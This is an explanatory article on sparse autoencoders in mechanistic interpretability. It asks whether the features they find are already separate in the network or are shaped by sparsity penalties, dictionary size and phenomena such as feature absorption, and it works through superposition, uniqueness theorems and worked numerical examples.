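# Whether sparse features in neural networks are naturally disentangled or shaped by the training method

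## Sparse dictionaries and four meanings of "disentangled"

Sparse dictionary learning methods express each vector in a data set as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list, called the dictionary. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed the approach in the 1990s for images and other signals. In recent years, it has also been used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, to analyse the activations of language models. The dictionary entries often look like separate concepts, each active on one recognisable kind of text. Researchers disagree about where that separation comes from. The network may already represent concepts separately, the sparsity requirement may separate them, or the researcher's settings, such as the size of the dictionary, may determine what appears as a concept.

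### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input or token (a word or a piece of a word). In some layers each number belongs to one neuron, but interpreting the vector neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

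Dictionary methods start from a different assumption: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that direction may run across many neurons. If the true features have strengths $f_i$ and directions $w_i$, the activation is

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i .$$

The linearity assumption allows a feature to be a complicated function of the text, and requires only that the step from feature strengths to the activation be linear. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Supporting evidence includes experiments in which adding a single direction to the activations changes a model's behaviour in the intended way. Counterexamples include features spread over several interacting subspaces.

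A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these nearly orthogonal directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a regular pentagon.

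Features interfere with each other when their directions are not orthogonal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates this interference for the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a readout along one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. Such errors are tolerable as long as few features are active together.

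Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie on orthogonal directions, both rotated 45° from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions do not overlap and the network loses no information.

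### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs each activation from only a few of its many units. It processes an activation $x$ in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias. The result is a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is normally much larger than the length of $x$.
2. A nonlinearity sets most of these numbers to zero. What remains is the code $z$, and each of its $m$ entries is the value of one latent.
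3. The decoder multiplies each active latent by that latent's own direction $d_i$ and adds the results to a bias $b$, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$.

Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty $S$ with weight $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues ran this on a layer of 512 neurons, with 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

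An activation of 512 numbers can be written as a combination of thousands of latents in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues explain that inferring the latents is possible only by assuming that few of them are active. They also feared that solvers stronger than an SAE might extract features that the network itself cannot access. Shi and colleagues call the units "latents" rather than "features" because a researcher has to establish that the two match.

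The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. A small change in a weight almost never changes this count, so it provides no gradient for training. The four common designs get around this in different ways.

The oldest approach uses the L1 penalty, $S(z)=\sum_i |z_i|$, which does have a gradient. But the penalty pushes every active latent towards zero, so the SAE underestimates the strength of features that are clearly present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also points out that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor lowers the penalty while leaving the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder direction at 1.

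TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets L0 directly. The main loss is reconstruction error alone, with a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Because $k$ is fixed, every input gets the same number of latents, however much information it contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) address this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold. In their runs, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80.

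JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it. Its loss penalises the L0 count directly, and training uses an approximate gradient for the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the sparsity term trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only from reconstruction error, as they do in TopK. Sparsity in these designs therefore shapes the directions only indirectly, by limiting which latents take part in the reconstruction.

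### What "disentangled" can mean

No single definition of disentanglement has won general acceptance, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, observed of an older literature on image models. For SAEs the word covers at least four properties:

1. Each latent matches one true feature.
2. The decoder directions are nearly orthogonal.
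3. The latents' activations are statistically uncorrelated across inputs.
4. Changing one latent leaves other concepts alone.

In the pentagon example, a dictionary can be disentangled in one of these senses but not in others. If an SAE recovers all five directions exactly, its latents match the true features as well as latents can, but its decoder directions are not orthogonal, because five directions in a plane cannot all be orthogonal to each other. Raising one feature by 1 also raises a plain readout along each neighbour by 0.31 and lowers the readout along each of the two remaining directions by 0.81. Editing one concept therefore changes the other four as well, unless later layers filter out the interference.

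The correlation between two latents depends on the data, not on the angle between their directions. Text about San Francisco is often also about California, so two latents that tracked these concepts perfectly would often fire together. A dictionary with uncorrelated latents would have to represent at least one of the concepts inaccurately.

Orthogonal directions and uncorrelated codes don't guarantee the right features either. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, produces both by construction. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) compares PCA with a sparse method on natural images. The sparse method's basis images show lines and edges. The leading PCA components also look oriented, but the paper attributes this to low spatial frequencies rather than oriented structure in the pictures.

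The effect of an edit must be tested separately because a latent can match a concept that the network represents but never uses. Barez and colleagues include specificity among their checks, which means testing whether a latent's causal effect is limited to its supposed concept or also involves others. Gao and colleagues measured something close to this by removing single latents and checking how few of the model's output scores changed. When they allowed more active latents, these effects became more concentrated, but explanations of the latents in terms of token patterns got worse. Both trends broke down once the number of active latents came near the dimension of the activations. A setting that improves a dictionary in one sense can therefore damage it in another, so the claim that an SAE "disentangles" a model means little unless the property measured is specified.

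### Why reconstruction cannot choose the axes

Suppose a dataset has only two points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, equally common. Each point contains one true feature, and the features lie along the axes. One dictionary uses the axes as its directions. Another uses the axes rotated by 45°, which gives the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. If codes may be negative, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. The rotated dictionary represents $(1,0)$ as $0.707$ times its first direction minus $0.707$ times its second, and $(0,1)$ as the sum of the same two terms.

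| Quantity | Axis dictionary | Rotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared codes per point | 1 | 1 |
| L1 cost per point | 1 | 1.414 |
| Active latents per point | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error if only one latent may be active | 0 | 0.5 |
| Covariance between the two codes | −0.25 | 0 |

Reconstruction error leaves the axes undetermined, and so would a penalty on the squares of the codes, which no rotation changes. The L1 cost does change. For a dictionary turned by an angle $\theta$ it equals $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is lowest exactly when the directions lie along the axes. TopK reaches the same choice by another route: with $k=1$ the rotated dictionary can no longer rebuild the points. With $k=2$ the rule removes nothing and the tie returns, so the sparsity level matters even here. (Most SAEs forbid negative codes. The rotated dictionary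 then needs a third direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and its L1 cost stays the same.)

In the last row of the table, the codes on the axes are perfectly anticorrelated, because one is on exactly when the other is off. The rotated codes have zero covariance, because one of them never varies, so PCA would choose the rotated directions. An L1 penalty selects the true features here even though their codes are more strongly correlated, so it is not equivalent to decorrelation.

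Which dictionary has the lower L1 penalty also depends on the data. At the point $(1,1)$, where both features are present, the penalty is 2 for the axis dictionary and 1.414 for the rotated one, because a single latent in the rotated dictionary covers both features. If such joint points are more than about 0.71 times as common as single-feature points, the rotated dictionary has the lower total penalty, so minimizing L1 favours it over the axis dictionary. An L1 penalty can therefore separate features that rarely occur together and still blend features that often do.

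Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem is much more general. If two or more independent factors with a joint probability density generate some data, infinitely many one-to-one transformations of the factors leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. For standard Gaussian factors, a rotation can do this. The original and transformed factors can generate exactly the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which set is the true one. Unsupervised disentanglement therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the preferred solution is the right one. In the two-point example, the L1 penalty supplies the preference, and the scarcity of joint points makes it correct.

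The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, whereas an SAE assumes a linear decoder and sparse codes. Under further conditions, other theorems guarantee that the dictionary is unique. The experiments in the same paper are still a reason for caution. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods, most of which tried to make the codes statistically independent. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Stronger regularisation generally made randomly sampled codes less correlated, as intended, but made the average codes, which people use as the representation, more correlated. The one clear exception was a method that directly penalised the covariance of the average codes.

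In a famous 1996 result, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse coding network, which rebuilds natural images from few active units, develops units much like the simple cells of the primary visual cortex. *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023) takes this result as its starting point. But many of the learned filters were shifted copies of one another, and *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) attributes this to the training procedure, which coded each image patch independently.

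### The question

The standard SAE loss contains reconstruction error and, in some designs, a sparsity penalty or a term for dead latents. It has no term for the covariance between latents or the angles between decoder directions, which a decorrelation penalty would add. The SAE design still implies some assumption about which latents are active together. *Priors in Time* (2025) rewrites TopK and BatchTopK as probability models and finds that both assign equal prior probability to every combination of a given number of active latents. Some combinations of real concepts are more common than others.

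Sparsity and good reconstruction are also not enough to ensure that latents match separate concepts. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would reveal no structure. When the latents of a real SAE do look like separate concepts, is that because of how the network arranges its features, the pressure towards few active latents, or the dictionary size and sparsity level the researcher chose? And when does the same procedure merge or split features instead?

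## The view that sparsity recovers features already in the network

On one view, the features are already separate in the network. Each activation is a sum of a few concept directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds those directions because no other dictionary describes the activations with so few active latents. If this is right, a decorrelation penalty would be unnecessary, and it could do harm where concepts occur together.

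The argument is geometric. If each activation may use at most $K$ directions from a finite dictionary, the possible sums lie in a finite collection of $K$-dimensional subspaces (planes if $K=2$). When $K$ is smaller than the dimension of the activations, these subspaces together have zero volume, so activations scattered through the whole space would have no exact sparse description. If a real layer's activations do have one, that reflects the structure of the layer. Sparsity also rules out the rotation that hides the true factors in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because the rotation would turn a code with a few non-zero entries into one with many.

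SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, however, and approximate sparse descriptions are much easier to come by than exact ones.

### The first evidence

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical latent in their main dictionary was interpretable, and that several latents were specific causal units that matched no single neuron. Their training objective did not use a latent's effect on the model's output, so they could use those effects to check separately what each latent meant. The same year, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently found interpretable latents in the small language model Pythia-70M.

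Neither result settled where the separation came from. Bricken and colleagues took no firm position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". But they thought that finding similar latents in different models suggested that features exist beyond any one model.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to build sparsity into the language model itself, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but many neurons still mixed concepts. To see why, suppose four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the mixed neuron. They argue that squared reconstruction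 error, which an SAE minimises, doesn't create the same incentive. The view therefore depends on sparsity and reconstruction together, since sparse activity alone does not separate concepts.

### When a sparse description is unique

Each activation must have only one sparse code given the dictionary, and the dictionary itself must be unique.

David Donoho and Michael Elad published the classic condition for codes in 2003. It uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions in the dictionary. If

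$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

then no activation has two different codes with at most $K$ active entries. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose two such codes produce the same activation. Their difference $h$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and the decoder maps it to zero.
2. Low coherence prevents the directions from cancelling each other. The squared length of the decoded difference is at least $(1-(2K-1)\mu)\|h\|^2$.
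3. The factor in brackets is positive, so $h$ must be zero and the codes are the same.

Under the same condition, minimising the L1 cost among exact codes also finds the right one.

In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the coherence, or largest absolute cosine between two different feature directions, is 0.81. This is below 1, so codes with one active feature are unique, but guaranteeing uniqueness with two active features would require a coherence below 1/3.

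The condition is strict at larger scales too. A set of $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions has a coherence of at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$, the Welch bound. For 4,096 latents and 512 neurons, the sizes in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, this minimum is 0.041. Even for an ideal dictionary of that size, the condition therefore guarantees unique codes for at most 12 active latents. One pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 reduces this to a single active latent. Codes with more active latents may still be unique, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

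In a 2015 paper, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, among others, proved uniqueness for the dictionary itself. Suppose, for example, that a dictionary has three directions in three-dimensional space and each input has two active features. If the two strengths vary freely, the activations fill parts of three planes, one for each pair of features. Any other dictionary that uses two directions per input has to cover the same planes. Finitely many lines cannot cover a plane, so each plane must be spanned by a pair of the other dictionary's directions. Any two of the planes meet in a line along the direction of the feature they share. This holds for both dictionaries, so they contain the same directions.

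Sparsity can recover the true features only if each one appears in different combinations with others. If the same two features were active on every input, the data would determine only the plane they span, not the direction of each feature within it.

Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of an L1 cost, a question closer to training. In 2010 they proved that it is, with high probability, if the dictionary is sufficiently incoherent and the sparse codes are randomly generated. Their result is for bases, which have exactly as many directions as dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition.

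### The atomic theory

These uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but nobody knows either number for a real language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the comparison to dictionaries of other sizes.

Their single postulate is that every activation equals $Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ true features, which they call atoms, and $z$ is a non-negative code with at most $K$ active entries. They call $K$ the description length. The matrix must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry property:

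$$\|Av\|_2 \ge \gamma\|v\|_2 \quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries,}$$

with a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The difference between two $K$-sparse codes has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so this condition directly guarantees that different codes produce different activations. It is less strict than low coherence, and random directions usually satisfy it if the space has enough dimensions.

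Theorem 1 also assumes that the codes are rich, meaning that for every set of $K$ features, some inputs contain exactly that set, with strengths varied enough to fill its subspace. Then no exact dictionary has a description length below $K$, and any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries has a description length of at least $2K$. For example, if $K$ is 32, an exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must use at least 64 active entries on some inputs.

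For almost every choice of directions, the penalty for a smaller dictionary is much larger still. A rival dictionary of size $M'$ that still has more entries than the space has dimensions needs a description length of at least $1+(d-1)(M-M')/M$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space. One embedding model in their experiments has 3,072 dimensions, so a rival dictionary a tenth smaller would need a description length of at least 309.

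Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person might coin the word "sidewalktree" to replace two standard words with one. But a tree on its own would then need two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree", instead of just "tree", and the invented vocabulary is no smaller than the standard one. The ordinary words are the better choice as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart.

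The theorems require rival dictionaries to satisfy the restricted isometry property too, so they establish uniqueness only among dictionaries that satisfy it. Suppose a dictionary contains orthogonal directions for tree and sidewalk, and also their normalised sum. Adding the first two and subtracting $\sqrt2$ times the third gives zero, so the dictionary fails the condition for every positive $\gamma$ once $K$ is at least 2. The theorems therefore exclude this dictionary, but a TopK SAE may learn all three directions, because the third lets it use one active latent instead of two whenever tree and sidewalk appear with equal strength. The condition also restricts near-duplicates, allowing two latents with a cosine of 0.99 only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.1. The theorems need no decorrelation penalty partly because they already assume that the directions are spread out.

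Theorem 2 drops the requirement of exact reconstruction and allows dictionaries that are too small. The learned dictionary must have description length $K$, satisfy the isometry condition, and reach a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. The assumptions about the data are:

- every input has exactly $K$ active features;
- whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least some fixed probability $\rho$;
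- the strengths of the active features vary freely, with a probability density bounded above and below.

The features need not be independent. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let the tail mass $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ then recovers, to any chosen accuracy, the direction and firing pattern of every feature with

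$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The proof follows the same route as the plane example: it matches whole subspaces and then intersects them to isolate single features.

If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha=2$ that is $\sqrt m$, a shrinking fraction of the dictionary as $m$ grows. The constant $C$ is a bigger problem. Tracing it through the published proof gives a value above $10^{19}$ even for $K=2$, and above $10^{3000}$ for $K=32$. Since a feature's frequency can't exceed 1, the guarantee applies only once the tail has practically vanished. Peng and colleagues say that their bound is not tight, and their simulations recover a much larger share of features. Theorem 2 is a reason to expect common features to be recovered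 first, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how many.

Theorem 3 covers a simple kind of hierarchy, in which an active parent feature always comes with exactly one of two children. The pair California and San Francisco shows what changes. If San Francisco never fires without California, then

$$z_C a_C + z_S a_S = (z_C+\lambda z_S)\,a_C + z_S\,(a_S-\lambda a_C)$$

for any $\lambda \ge 0$. Both sides use two latents, and the latents fire on the same inputs. The direction for San Francisco may therefore contain any amount of "minus California" without affecting sparsity or reconstruction. The theorem guarantees the firing patterns of sufficiently common families, but makes no such promise about directions. A researcher who wants to edit San Francisco alone needs the direction too.

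The proofs also have a formal version in Lean, a proof-checking language. Because they start from the postulate, they cannot show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues remark that the strength of the proofs' conclusion might even count against the postulate. Their evidence for the postulate comes from predictions about SAEs of different sizes and SAEs trained on different data, which they found to hold in two text-embedding models.

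### Whether SAE training reaches the true features

A unique best dictionary is of little use if the SAE loss is minimized by a different one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE with no biases, a decoder that is the transpose of the encoder, and a loss that includes only reconstruction error. In this setup, the true features fire independently, and each is absent with probability $S$.

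They prove that full recovery is optimal as $S$ approaches 1. Nearly every non-empty input then contains a single feature, so nothing interferes with it. At ordinary sparsity, the same encoder can fail badly. For example, when three features at 120° to each other have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

The result also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can meet this condition, so the theorem allows at most twice as many features as dimensions. The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, exceeds this limit. Even when only one of its features is active, a plain ReLU encoder also activates the two neighbours at 0.31. A threshold above 0.31 would remove these extra activations.

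Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. For a plain ReLU encoder, this is true only if the number of active latents is also limited. Suppose four features form two opposite pairs along the axes of a plane, and all four latents are rotated by 45°. An opposite pair of ReLU latents can reproduce any value along its line, positive or negative, so the rotated SAE still reconstructs every activation perfectly, even though each of its latents responds to two features. Allowing only one active latent removes the ambiguity, as it did in the two-point example. Uniqueness therefore requires the SAE's code to be sparse, as well as the network's features.

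Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ and split the expected loss by the number of features present in the input. As sparsity $S$ approaches 1, the main term contains only the error on inputs with a single feature, and inputs with two or more features contribute on the order of $(1-S)^2$. The loss falls to that order if and only if the SAE reconstructs every feature perfectly when it appears alone.

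Tang and colleagues treat this as the condition for recovering the features, but the rotated SAE also satisfies it, because an SAE can reconstruct a lone feature perfectly without representing it in a single latent. They also prove that the loss has worse local minima, where one latent represents several features. They give no guarantee that training avoids these minima, and they leave the case of moderate sparsity open.

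*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training procedure called bias adaptation recovers the features. The procedure has no sparsity penalty and instead adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires on a chosen fraction of inputs.

Their uniqueness theorem requires that each input contain a small, bounded number of features, that feature directions be nearly orthogonal, and that features be substantially strong when present. Features must also rarely co-occur, meaning that among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. The theorem compares only factorisations that meet all these conditions, and it counts a feature as recovered even if another factorisation splits it into several parts.

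Chen and colleagues tested the co-occurrence limit on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per input and 2,048 latents. Recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. With 100,000 features, the limit would be about 0.3%. Text about San Francisco mentions California far more often than that, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary related concepts like these.

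The proof that training succeeds also simplifies the SAE. It assumes that the feature directions are random, the biases stay fixed, and the output is so small that the latents don't affect each other's updates, so each latent moves only towards the inputs that activate it. The proof shows how rare firing can lead a latent to a single feature, but it leaves out the competition between latents to explain the same activation, which is a central part of normal SAE training.

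### The search for atoms in language models

Hu and colleagues looked for fundamental units in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran about 20,000 names of people, places and things through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained JumpReLU SAEs on them with an L1 penalty. The SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance on average. In a comparison of training sources, the SAEs did this with eight to ten active latents per input.

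Hu and colleagues trained with sparsity penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and got nearly identical loss curves. They conclude that the activations are intrinsically easy to describe sparsely. If they are right, this is good evidence that sparsity merely reveals features already in the network.

A simpler explanation, though, is that Hu and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder without additional constraints, so the SAE could avoid most of the L1 penalty through the rescaling that Rajamanoharan and colleagues described. The coefficient would then matter little whatever the structure of the activations. Similar loss curves also don't show that the three runs learned the same latents.

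Another possibility is that the dictionaries memorised the names. The Gemma2-2B dictionaries have more than 36,000 latents, well above the number of names, and the reported scores come from the names used in training. Hu and colleagues found that reconstruction became reliable only once the number of latents passed a threshold that depended on the amount of data. They interpreted this threshold as the point at which the dictionary has enough latents to represent all the atoms, but a dictionary would also need enough latents to memorise the names. Testing on names outside the training set would be a better test.

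Some of the latents do not look fundamental. In layer 1 of Gemma2-2B, one latent fires on Beijing, Seoul, the book of 1 Maccabees and the choreographer Ulysses Dove. By layer 6, another fires almost entirely on Chinese places, companies and institutions. An AI judge, with manual checks, rated the new latents as more consistent in meaning than neurons or the latents of existing SAEs.

Hu and colleagues also report that their latents are almost orthogonal, under an inner product they define for the purpose. Their reason for replacing the usual one is sound. Multiply the final activations by an invertible matrix, compensate in the output layer, and the model's predictions stay the same while the angles between directions change. If the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions, the new inner product of two directions is

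$$d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_j .$$

Would a random dictionary pass the same check? Suppose $m$ random directions span a space of $n$ dimensions. The matrix of all their new inner products is a projection of rank $n$, and the squares of its entries always add up to $n$, whatever the directions are. In a random dictionary the diagonal entries are all close to $n/m$. Dividing by them gives a typical cosine of

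$$\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}},$$

which is the Welch bound again. For 36,864 directions in 2,304 dimensions it is 0.02, or about one degree away from a right angle. A random dictionary therefore passes, because the inner product itself spreads out the directions from which it is built.

The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' stability score, which is the largest share of pairs and inputs for which the coherence condition holds. With ten active latents, the condition requires cosines below 0.053, and about 99% of pairs in the random example satisfy it. Their average score for Gemma2-2B is 99.74%. The uniqueness theorem requires every pair to be below the limit, but with about 37,000 latents, that score allows up to 1.8 million pairs above it. However, a random dictionary would not explain 99.9% of the variance with eight to ten active latents, so the real evidence for sparse structure is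 that result, to the extent that it holds for new names.

### What real activations would have to satisfy

None of these theorems shows how sparse a real layer is. Their $K$ is a maximum over all inputs, and a token deep in a long document may carry far more information than an isolated name. Theorem 2 of the atomic theory also assumes that the learned dictionary uses the correct $K$. Peng and colleagues set the number of active latents by hand in their experiments, from 32 in small dictionaries to 128 in the largest. They still consider the choice important, although their simulations suggest some tolerance for error.

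Linearity is just as hard to confirm. On the name activations, two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, explained only 48.8% of the variance on average, though they were at a disadvantage because they were trained on continuous text rather than isolated names. Some of the unexplained variance could come from rare features that the dictionaries had no room for, as the atomic theory would predict, and some could come from structure that is not a sum of directions. Curved arrangements of activations, such as those for dates and colours, do not settle whether features are linear, because Peng and colleagues show that a small set of linear features can produce them if the features' strengths vary together.

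Finally, the features must sometimes fire separately. If two concepts always occur together in the training text, a single latent can represent both and no sparse method can separate them, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. This can happen even if the network stores the concepts in different directions and would use them separately on other text. The researcher's choice of text therefore helps determine which network features an SAE can recover.

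## The view that the training objective shapes the features

The uniqueness theorems assume that features combine fairly freely, but many concepts are nested. Every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. When concepts are nested, the sparsest description of the activations may not give each concept its own latent, yet training pushes an SAE towards that description. On this second view, a dictionary's structure partly reflects its loss function, so a different objective could make the same network appear to contain different concepts.

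### Absorption in numbers

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have orthogonal unit directions $a$ and $c$, and each has strength 1 when it fires. The child fires only when the parent does, and in 20% of those cases. When the parent fires, the activation is therefore $a$ in 80% of cases and $a+c$ in the other 20%.

A faithful dictionary contains the parent direction $a$ and the child direction $c$. Another dictionary keeps $a$ but replaces $c$ with $(a+c)/\sqrt2$. Its second latent represents the child and the parent together, so the parent latent can stay off when the child is present.

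| Per firing of the parent | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (80%) | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child (20%) | both latents at 1 | child latent at 1.414 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean L1 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Mean L0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their losses differ only in sparsity, and the absorbed code is sparser by either measure. Its parent latent fires only when the parent feature is present without the child feature. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name.

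If the decoder has no bias, the absorbed code is also the best possible one. With non-negative codes and directions of length 1, the L1 cost of an exact reconstruction cannot be smaller than the length of the activation. The absorbed code reaches this minimum on every input. (The same inequality favours ever finer splitting when latents are plentiful.)

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the phenomenon its name and proved that the L1 cost falls steadily as the child latent takes over more of the parent's direction. Their proof lets the decoder directions grow longer, which would lower the mean L1 in the example to 1.0. With directions of length 1 the saving is smaller but still steady. If the child latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, an input with both features costs

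$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$.

They also trained SAEs on synthetic data with the same proportions. The data had four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, with the parent active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. When all four features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the child fired only with the parent, the parent latent stopped firing whenever the child feature was active, and the child latent's direction became a mixture of the parent and child feature directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

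Absorption still occurred, in a weaker form, when Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength so that one latent could no longer represent both parent and child exactly. The child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent latent added the remaining 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, and nothing when it was 0.75. Peng and colleagues' theorems assume that strengths vary freely. This variation removes most of the reduction in L0 that absorption provides, but an L1 penalty still favors absorption because it penalizes a weakly active latent less than a strongly active one.

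In another experiment, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its firings, and the parent latent still dropped to 0.67 when both features were present. If the child latent absorbs a small share $\delta$ of the parent feature, the L1 penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$, while the squared error on inputs with the child alone rises in proportion to $\delta^2$. A little absorption therefore always lowers the loss, and lowers it more when the child rarely appears alone.

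Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents per input still absorbed the parent feature when trained on a similar data set of 12 features. Because the average number of active latents is fixed, representing parent and child with one latent frees the other to represent something else, which lowers the reconstruction error.

### Which latents can coexist

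*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general condition that explains these results. Dorrell analyses an idealised dictionary with non-negative codes, directions of length 1, and a loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty. The analysis assumes the best possible code for every input, whereas a real SAE computes its code with a simple encoder. At a local minimum, no small change to the codes or directions can lower the loss, and this restricts how the latents may relate to one another.

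Choose a latent $d$ and consider only the inputs on which it is off. On each of these inputs, describe every other latent by its activity divided by its average over all inputs, minus 1. This number is $-1$ when the latent is off and large when a rare latent is on. The convex hull of these descriptions is the set of all their weighted averages. Dorrell's condition is that the negative cosines between $d$'s direction and the other directions must lie in this set:

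$$-\cos\theta_d \in \operatorname{conv}\left\{\frac{z^{(i)}}{\bar z}-1 \;:\; z_d^{(i)}=0\right\},$$

where the division applies to each latent separately.

For two latents the hull is just an interval. If both are sometimes off together, the condition becomes

$$1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest activity of latent 2 while latent 1 is off}}{\text{average activity of latent 2}},$$

and the same must hold with the two latents exchanged. The left side is never more than 2. Suppose two features fire independently, each on 5% of inputs with strength 1. The right side is then $1/0.05 = 20$, so the pair passes whatever the angle between the directions. This is why training can keep independent sparse features apart without any term that pushes them apart.

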